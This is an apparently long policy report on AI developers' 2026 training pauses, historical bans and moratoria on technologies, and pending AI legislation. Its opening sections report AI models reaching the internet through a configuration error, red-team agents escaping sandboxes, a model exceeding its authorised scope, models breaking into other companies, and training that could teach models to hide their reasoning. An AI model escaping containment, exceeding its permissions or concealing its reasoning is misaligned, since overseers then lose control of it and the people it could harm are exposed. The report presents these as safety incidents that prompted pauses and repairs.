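| OpenAI, September | A research model got online | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Security tests, repairs and better shutdown systems |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions in tests | The model's planned release | Open-ended | Unclear |
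| Anthropic, November | No incident | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Higher safety and security standards |

OpenAI used its August pause to strengthen its research systems and move staff to security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks, but the largest planned training run stayed on hold while OpenAI ran smaller ones to check the models' behaviour. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

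Just over three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. This time, before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI found no easy way for the agents to have also hidden from its monitors. It repaired the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. METR and Redwood have not verified OpenAI's repairs to the weaknesses they found in their own review.

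In late September, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a model protects customers, but does much less to contain it if the company keeps running it internally; the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, for example, was never meant for release.

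Anthropic's first slowdown came before anyone knew about the break-ins. By spring it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some training runs accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it was doing. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair.

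The company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review, and later paused higher-risk training environments. The pause gave it time to build a program that detects attempts to escape, blocks them and alerts a person. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or a better version of the program.

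The slowdown Anthropic announced on 30 November comes closest to what advocates of delay want, because it postpones a new frontier model before anything has gone wrong with it. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, and it is transferring more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The delay could last beyond January if the safeguards are not ready, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop its successors. But the delay applies only to pretraining, so the company can still improve its existing models through post-training.

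### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the risks of its own models, and a new version took effect without it on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies partly on Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

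Race models would predict Anthropic's withdrawal of the pledge, since a company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. But Anthropic still slowed down later, pausing training in the summer and postponing its next model in the autumn.

The later pauses are still a poor substitute for the pledge. When a company pledges in advance to stop under certain conditions, rivals and the public can criticise it for carrying on. With a discretionary pause, the company decides afterwards whether the danger was serious enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a credible commitment can lead a rival to slow down too, but a rival can rely much less on a pause that may end in a few weeks. The old pledge was not very credible either, since Anthropic could remove it when it became inconvenient. Anthropic now says it wants a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate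 its pace, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legislation.

### What voluntary delay has achieved

The pauses led OpenAI to find and close escape routes it had not known about, and Anthropic to install monitoring it had lacked when its models broke into other companies. During its tests, OpenAI also found a dangerous flaw in a widely used data compression tool, whose developers then released corrected versions. The pauses also show that a leading company can stop important work at short notice, although OpenAI says its response involved "significant cost and delays to frontier research". This gives some support to Geoffrey Irving's view that companies exaggerate how hard it is to stop on their own.

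It is much harder to say whether the pauses made a catastrophe less likely. OpenAI's August pause did not prevent the September incident, which OpenAI says it contained. In every case the company chose what would trigger the pause and decided when it had done enough. Most of the pauses came in response to a failure, which is too late if the first serious failure is irreversible.

The pauses were also short. None of the completed halts in training came close to the six months proposed in the 2023 open letter, and Anthropic's latest delay would have to run well past January to do so. Competition probably limits how long pauses can last. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A company can therefore pause long enough to repair a sandbox or retrain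 its monitors, but if alignment takes years to solve, a company that waited for it alone would lose its lead.

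## Historical cases of technologies delayed or banned

The AI companies' pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, but advocates of a pause or ban want to delay AGI for years. To find out whether restraint can last that long, researchers have collected cases of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or banned, and asked why they did so.

### How researchers choose their cases

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, covers technologies that looked strategically promising but that people postponed, dropped or never built, whatever the reason. For centuries nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills, because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. France abandoned hovertrains because of officials' conflicts of interest. Maas later wrote that his list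 had about 160 candidates and that many needed much more analysis.

A list this broad is useful for finding the many ways a technology can stall, but some of its cases have little to do with concern about harm. Electric cars are a doubtful example. Maas attributes their decline in the United States after the 1900s to buyers' preference for petrol cars, which they considered more masculine and better for touring, but the poor batteries of the time are at least as plausible an explanation.

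In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), AI Impacts co-founder Katja Grace names about ten technologies whose progress she guesses has been much slower than it could have been because of worries about safety or ethics. AI Impacts then set a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, counting a case only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, and then choose promising ones to study.

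They have investigated three. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value that people gave up in each:

- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- Nuclear power could have saved some countries $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year.
- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, could have saved $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

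These sums are tempting, but it is unclear who would have received them. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A vaccine maker would not necessarily have earned more by finishing a month or two earlier, even if the public would have gained enormously.

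Both projects also looked for cases of restraint, so neither can show how often attempts at restraint succeed. Maas points to an opposite bias, which is that people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop better than the weapons that nobody built. He is probably right, but nobody knows how large either bias is.

Five cases come up often in arguments about AI. They range from a voluntary pause of a few months to a treaty that every country has joined.

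### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how another scientist, Robert Pollack, insisted that the experiment could spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Mertz dropped the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had moved antibiotic-resistance genes and animal DNA into bacteria, and more laboratories were preparing to do the same.

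In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), an open letter published in *Science* that July, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and asked for an international meeting early the next year.

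No inspectors enforced the recombinant DNA moratorium. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all of them observed it. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume most of the work.

Their agreement was a containment policy in the technical sense. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sorts experiments into four levels of risk and matches each to a level of protection, from laboratory coats to airlocks and filtered exhaust air. It also recommends using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory as a biological barrier. Some experiments remained off limits, including those with genes from highly dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health, which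 funded most of the research, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976 and could withhold funding from anyone who ignored them. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, and the agency relaxed the rules.

The moratorium worked well as a short delay. It lasted seven months, had a meeting planned to end it, and gave scientists time to design safer experiments, and they kept to it. They had more incentive to break the rules that followed, because the research could lead to valuable products. Stanford had filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Yi reports that a team at the University of California, San Francisco later broke the rules while racing to clone the insulin gene.

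The Future of Life Institute modelled its early work on Asilomar. It held an invitation-only conference, published principles for AI and later called for a pause. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that it also copied Asilomar's faults, since a small group of experts decided what counted as a risk. The Asilomar model is also harder to apply to AGI in practice, because most of the biologists depended on one public funder, while the leading AI companies depend on investors and customers, who want the product.

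### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has 188 members, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025). The treaty has no verification system, partly because a weapons programme is hard to distinguish from ordinary biology.

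The Soviet Union was among the first members of the Biological Weapons Convention and built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing. It hid much of the programme inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that it took defectors to expose the programme. The first senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

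Imperiale and Casadevall consider the convention a success because there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in its 50 years. That record is impressive, although the treaty may not deserve all the credit, because biological weapons are hard to aim and an attacker risks retaliation. The convention has a much worse record on preventing development. Imperiale and Casadevall leave out the Soviet Union, one of its two most powerful members, which violated it with a weapons programme for well over a decade.

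For AGI, the record on development is more relevant. A stock of anthrax does no harm while it stays in storage, so a country can break the rules on production without causing a catastrophe. But if a sufficiently capable AGI could escape during testing, building it secretly might be enough to cause one.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb. Under this proposal, the Baruch Plan, it would have given up its weapons only after a system of control was in place, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a lesson for AI from the researcher Boudreaux, that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could raise the same objection to an AI pause that began while American companies were ahead.

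The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was a more modest bargain. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate on disarmament. The others agreed not to acquire any, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that these other countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors at first focused on sites that governments had declared, and they did not discover a large secret programme in Iraq until after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then sought wider powers, which many but not all countries have accepted.

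Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. That is a serious failure, but nuclear weapons have spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and most of them ended without a weapon. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

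Some countries had reasons beyond the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. They received something in return for restraint or expected to suffer if they went ahead. Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on allies such as South Korea and Taiwan.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty for its wording, but notes that the treaty limits a threat that already exists, while a ban on superintelligence would stop one from coming into existence. That could make agreement easier, because no country would have to give up a weapon it relied on. The draft cites the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for dealing with a new technology. Governments adopted it before any army had used such lasers in battle,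 but armies lost little by agreeing because they had plenty of other weapons.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

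The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol at first agreed only to halve CFC production by the end of the century. As the evidence improved and substitutes became available, they tightened the agreement to a near-total phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Rich countries paid into a fund that helped the others switch. Members also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave outsiders a reason to join, and every member of the United Nations eventually did.

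Governments report their own production of CFCs, but scientists can also detect hidden production by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one type, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there took action.

The Montreal Protocol ended almost all production of CFCs, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. It is the most successful of the five cases and one of the easiest, because other chemicals could replace CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, and the largest CFC manufacturers could expect to sell the replacements.

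### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, sperm or egg, so the resulting person can pass the change on to children. CRISPR, a new and cheap editing tool, made this realistic after 2012. *Trust in Science* compares the scientists' response with the events that led to the Asilomar conference. In both cases, informal discussions led to a published call for a halt, and then to a larger conference.

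The organisers of the International Summit on Human Gene Editing, held in Washington in December 2015, said it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to create a child until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad social consensus. The Statement on Superintelligence set nearly the same two conditions ten years later. Many countries already prohibited heritable editing, but no global treaty did, and the organisers could not enforce their declaration.

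In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Chinese guidelines forbade such work, but He Jiankui had concealed it from most of his colleagues, and the public learned of it only after the twins were born. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. China later made such editing a specific crime.

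Nobody else announced a similar birth in the next few years. Grace finds it notable that countries have barely pursued genetic improvement, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. But the incentive is weaker than it looks, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can already have embryos tested and choose a healthy one, and any advantage to a country would take decades to appear.

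The case also shows that one determined person can break a strong norm. He harmed, at most, three children and their families. His punishment could deter the next scientist, but punishment would come too late after an irreversible loss of control over AGI.

### Comparing the cases with AGI

The cases differ in how much people gave up, how many could have broken the rules, how easily others would have noticed, what alternatives they had, and how much people agreed about the harm. The ratings in this table are judgements based on the histories, not measurements.

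| Case | Value given up | Capable actors | Visibility of violations | Substitutes | Agreement on the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Low: a few months of research | Few laboratories, most with public funding | Medium: scientists publish their results | Other experiments, then weakened bacteria | High that the risk was unknown, low on its size |
| Biological weapons | Low for countries with other powerful weapons | Dozens of countries | Low | Nuclear and conventional weapons | High |
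| Nuclear weapons | High for countries with dangerous rivals | Dozens of countries | Medium to high | Protection by an ally | High |
| CFCs | Low once replacements existed | Few large producers | High | Good | High after 1985 |
| Heritable genome editing | Low so far | Many clinics and laboratories | Low before a birth | Embryo testing | High on present safety, low on a permanent ban |
| AGI | Potentially very high | Few companies now, probably more later | Medium | Partial | Low |

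The comparison between AGI and past technologies is weakest on value. AI companies hope to automate a large part of the world's labour, and they could charge for it. Korzekwa expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. The main doubt about the AI Impacts cases therefore makes them weaker precedents for AGI.

Maas adds that technologies were easier to abandon when they needed years of work before earning any money. AI companies, by contrast, can sell every intermediate model. Governments have even stronger motives than money. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, they increasingly associate AI with survival and military advantage, which makes even a conditional pause politically fragile.

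Grace answers part of this well by arguing that AGI has no value to its builders if it would probably destroy them, so declining to build it is not a sacrifice. But the argument works only for people who accept the premise, so how much a company thinks it is giving up depends on how dangerous it thinks AGI is.

The feature of AGI that most favors containment is that only a few companies can train a frontier model. In this respect, AGI is more like CFCs than genome editing. This advantage will probably shrink as training gets cheaper, so it could support a short pause but not a permanent ban.

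AI development is harder to detect than nuclear weapons programmes but easier to detect than biological ones. Large data centres are as conspicuous as nuclear plants, but it is harder to tell what they are being used for. Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise argues that AI could need more monitoring than other technologies because its infrastructure has so many harmless uses. Tracking chips might help inspectors, but AI violations would leave nothing like the atmospheric traces that can reveal breaches of some other bans without anyone's cooperation.

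Aguirre's specialised and supervised systems are partial substitutes for AGI. They might provide much of the medicine and science that people want from it, but they would be less useful to a company that wants to do without workers and would do little to reassure a government that fears a rival's AGI. Countries without nuclear weapons could rely on an ally's, but it is unclear whether an ally could offer similar protection against AGI.

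There is little agreement about the harm AGI could cause. The case against CFCs became much stronger once scientists had measured the ozone hole, and everyone knew after 1945 what a nuclear weapon could do. Nobody has observed a loss of control over AGI, and only about a third of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey wanted slower progress. Asilomar suggests that a pause may still be possible. The biologists agreed to delay some recombinant DNA experiments because they did not know the risk, although they were giving up much less than AI developers would be.

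A disaster short of extinction could change opinion quickly. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. Korzekwa warns that the public's reaction to such events is hard to steer. Many people took the Chernobyl accident as a reason to abolish nuclear power rather than to build safer reactors. An AI disaster might produce a ban that is too broad or misses the dangerous systems.

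Most earlier technologies became more dangerous as people built more of them, so even partly successful restrictions were useful. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, and a world with nine nuclear powers is probably safer than one with 25. Korzekwa notes that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would not be good enough. This difference matters more than anything in the table. None of the five cases had decades of perfect compliance. The argument applies fully only to systems that could cause a catastrophe on their own. With weaker systems, having fewer would still be safer.

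### Suleyman's contrary reading

In *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar argue that useful technologies get cheaper and spread, and that attempts to resist them have nearly always failed in the long run. Their examples include the Ottoman Empire, which resisted the printing press, and the Luddites, English workers who smashed textile machines. They treat nuclear weapons as a partial exception, which they attribute to the weapons' cost, complexity and terrifying power, and to decades of diplomacy.

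The table supports much of this. Restraint worked best where people gave up little or could get what they wanted another way. Countries with the strongest reasons to want nuclear weapons often got them. AGI would be highly valuable and has only partial substitutes, so by Suleyman's reasoning it should be very hard to hold back for long.

The claim is too strong as a general rule, though. CFCs were cheap, useful and already in millions of homes when governments phased them out. A more accurate rule is that bans tend to fail when they deny people something they badly want and cannot get another way. The recombinant DNA moratorium was not a failure either, even though the technology later spread widely, because the scientists who proposed it meant it to be temporary.

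"In the long run" can also cover delays of centuries. Istanbul got its first officially approved press for books in Turkish in the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. A delay that long would be more than enough for anyone who wants 20 years to work on AI alignment, even though Suleyman can count it as a failed attempt to stop printing. Maas counts the 250-year restriction on firearms in Tokugawa Japan as a case of restraint because it lasted so long, although historians dispute how far it went. He and Suleyman disagree more about how long a delay must last to be worthwhile than about what happened.

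The Ottoman and Japanese cases offer little reassurance to a country considering stopping AGI development alone. Printing continued in Europe while the Ottomans resisted it. Japan's isolation ended in the 1850s, when American warships arrived with better guns. One country can delay a technology for centuries if its rivals are far away, but the leading AI developers are only months apart in capability.

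AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* disputes the claim that a long ban on AI would require a global police state. Governments have restricted other technologies for decades without one. This is a fair reply to people who think any lasting restriction leads to tyranny. Still, those governments could tolerate some violations, and a ban that tolerated none might require harsher enforcement.

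### How much a few dissimilar cases can support

Five cases are too few to estimate the probability that an AGI ban would hold. The cases differ on every feature, so nobody can tell how much of the Montreal Protocol's success came from good substitutes and how much from the visible harm. The ratings also rely on hindsight. CFC substitutes look like an obvious advantage now, but in the early 1980s manufacturers said that replacements would be costly and slow to develop.

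However, a few cases are enough to refute the claim that technology is unstoppable, and they show that countries sometimes give up things they could have built. They also show that signing a treaty does not by itself prevent cheating, since the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes that voluntary measures will not be enough for frontier AI because the incentives to break them are too strong. The history is consistent with this view, since the only purely voluntary pause that everyone observed was short and required little sacrifice.

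Asilomar is a reasonable precedent for a brief pause in AGI development with a planned review, followed by strict rules. A pause that lasts until some condition is met has less historical support. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined major arms control and environmental agreements, including the three treaties discussed here, and found that none specified criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their terms for ending mainly cover what happens when one country wants to leave. Negotiators who want a conditional pause would have to write the criteria for ending it themselves.

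Bans that the most powerful countries apply to themselves have the least precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the countries with the most advanced nuclear weapons keep them, while its other members agreed not to acquire any. The United States and the Soviet Union both agreed to give up biological weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union secretly continued its program. An AGI ban would have to restrain the United States and China first, because their companies are closest to building it.

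## Laws and bills that would regulate, pause or ban advanced AI

Bills in the United States Congress would pause or ban the most advanced AI, but none had passed by December 2026. The laws already in force, such as those in California and the European Union, let companies keep training more capable models as long as they assess the risks and report serious incidents. A Senate bill on federal testing and an outline by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are stricter than these laws but less strict than the proposed pauses and bans.

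| Text | Who it covers | Main rule | Who decides | Penalty | When it ends | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | The company, then the state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | No end date | In force |
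| EU AI Act | Providers of the largest general-purpose models, normally those above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No end date | In force |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Take part in federal testing | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day | After seven years, unless Congress renews it | Not passed |
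| Amodei's outline | Developers of frontier models | Tests, a waiting period, limits tied to safeguards | Government agencies and licensed testers | Government can block a model | Depends on the rule | An essay, not a bill |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | Anyone building or upgrading an AI data centre | Stop construction and upgrades | Congress | No fine or prison term | When Congress passes further laws | Not passed |
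| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538): pause | Developers of models at or above 10²⁵ operations | Stop development | New Department of AI | Up to 20 years in prison, dissolution of the company | When the department has staff and rules | Not passed |
| The same bill: ban | Everyone | No development or deployment of ASI | New Department of AI | The same | No end date | Not passed |

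This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Rules already in force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement is useful because an unreleased model did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face.

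SB 53 requires companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish but lets them decide what to commit to. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February, as long as it explained why.

The EU AI Act lets officials overrule companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold. It must then test the model, including by simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding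 documents, evaluating models itself, fining providers, and ordering them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

That is strict regulation, but not a licensing system, because a provider can start training or selling a model without the Commission's approval. The Act also largely exempts research done before a model reaches the market and models that a company uses only internally. The Commission would therefore have much more power over a chatbot on sale in Paris than over an experimental model in a laboratory, even if the experimental model were more dangerous.

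The United States has no comparable federal law. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release.

### Compulsory federal testing

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025, and it has one co-sponsor from each party. It would require the Department of Energy to start a testing programme within 90 days. Developers would have to give the department whatever it asked for, including code, training data and weights. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) says the tests would include classified evaluations and attacks at least as strong as those used in practice to defeat a model's safeguards.

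Developers would have to take part in these tests but, according to Legisletter, would not have to pass them. A company that cooperated could apparently deploy a model that had performed badly, unless another law prevented it. The bill seems mainly a way for the government to find out what stricter law it needs. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent rules, which could include licences, and would also prepare containment protocols and options for extreme cases, including nationalisation.

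The bill prohibits deployment without testing. Under its definition, reproduced on Congress.wiki, a developer deploys a model by releasing it, selling it or giving anyone access to it outside the developer's custody. This includes publishing an open-source model, which is sensible because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A developer that only uses a model inside the company has not deployed it, but would still have to submit it for testing.

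A company with revenue of $36.5 billion a year takes in $100 million a day, so the minimum fine of $1 million a day would cost it 1% of its revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to about $1.1 billion. California's maximum fine for one violation would equal about 15 minutes of the company's revenue.

As of June 2026, the bill's latest recorded action was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. Its contents could also become law through a much broader draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, which includes an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and an obligation to participate.

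Civil Beat's *SB 2923* (2026) describes a Hawaii bill that would bar anyone from deploying an AI product in the state without first submitting proof of its safety to a new office. This would put more of the burden on developers, since a regulator would not have to show that a product was dangerous. But the bill covers AI products in general, so the makers of a harmless scheduling program might have to prove its safety too. Its sponsors introduced it in January 2026, and it has not become law.

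### Amodei's outline

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he argued that AI progress should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. A second part followed on 30 November, with what he called an early outline of possible legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describe its five rules:

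1. Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. A powerful new model would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before helping to build a more capable one.
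5. If a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, the government could block its training or deployment.

Several of these rules would apply before release, which makes the outline stricter than S. 2938. Companies would remain liable for any harm they caused, even if they followed every rule, and states could pass stricter laws.

Amodei's fifth rule amounts to a conditional pause, although he writes that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". If developers could not improve their safeguards for two years, a regulator could stop them from training more capable models for two years. The rule's strictness would depend on where the government set the limits and what evidence of improvement it accepted, both of which the outline leaves to future legislation.

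The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one. Suppose that a company needs 180 days to build a new model with the help of its existing one. It finishes a better model, which would do the same job faster, but has to keep using the old one until the waiting period ends. The time to build the next model would then be:

| Waiting period | New model works twice as fast | New model works ten times as fast |
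|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

A 60-day wait makes development take a third longer if the new model is twice as fast, and four times as long if the new model is ten times as fast. The rule therefore slows development most when progress is about to become explosive, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself has much less effect in either case. But a waiting period would only delay the acceleration. After the wait, the company could use its faster model to build several successors, and it could start using each of those for development 60 days after its training ended.

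The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* suggests that the question of regulation is urgent because AI is speeding up its own development. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Amodei says that models cannot yet build their successors without human involvement but may soon be able to.

### A moratorium on data centres

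Senator Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. The bill would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers or cools its hardware with liquid.

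The moratorium would slow the growth of computing power but would not stop AI development, because companies could keep training models in the data centres they already had. A 20-megawatt site can run roughly 14,000 leading AI chips, enough to repeat the training of GPT-4 in about six weeks, and many existing sites are far larger.

The moratorium would stay in place until Congress passed laws requiring the federal government to review the safety of AI products before their release. Congress would also have to pass laws that prevented AI from taking people's jobs, shared the companies' wealth with the public, and ensured that new data centres did not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or go ahead without local consent. A company could therefore prove its models safe and still be unable to build new data centres. However, a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting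 these conditions.

The export rule would probably have the most immediate effect abroad. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Almost no country has such laws, so the rule would cut off allies such as Japan and Germany as well as China. This might give other governments a strong reason to regulate AI, but it would also encourage them to find other suppliers.

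According to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the bill made no recorded progress after its introduction.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Casar announced their stricter bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that, under the bill's text, the pause on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations would begin immediately. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit a plan before developing a model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

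The pause ends only when the department is fully staffed and has set its rules, so a president would have power over it. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts empty, while one who liked AI could end it sooner by quickly appointing people who would write weak rules. A fixed date for review by Congress would make both tactics harder.

A person who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk, means forcing it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. This would stop even a rich company that could easily afford a fine, but it is so drastic that officials might hesitate to use it against a company with millions of customers.

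Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, for example, told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times. That view is also consistent with supporting a long pause with a planned review instead of a permanent ban.

### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

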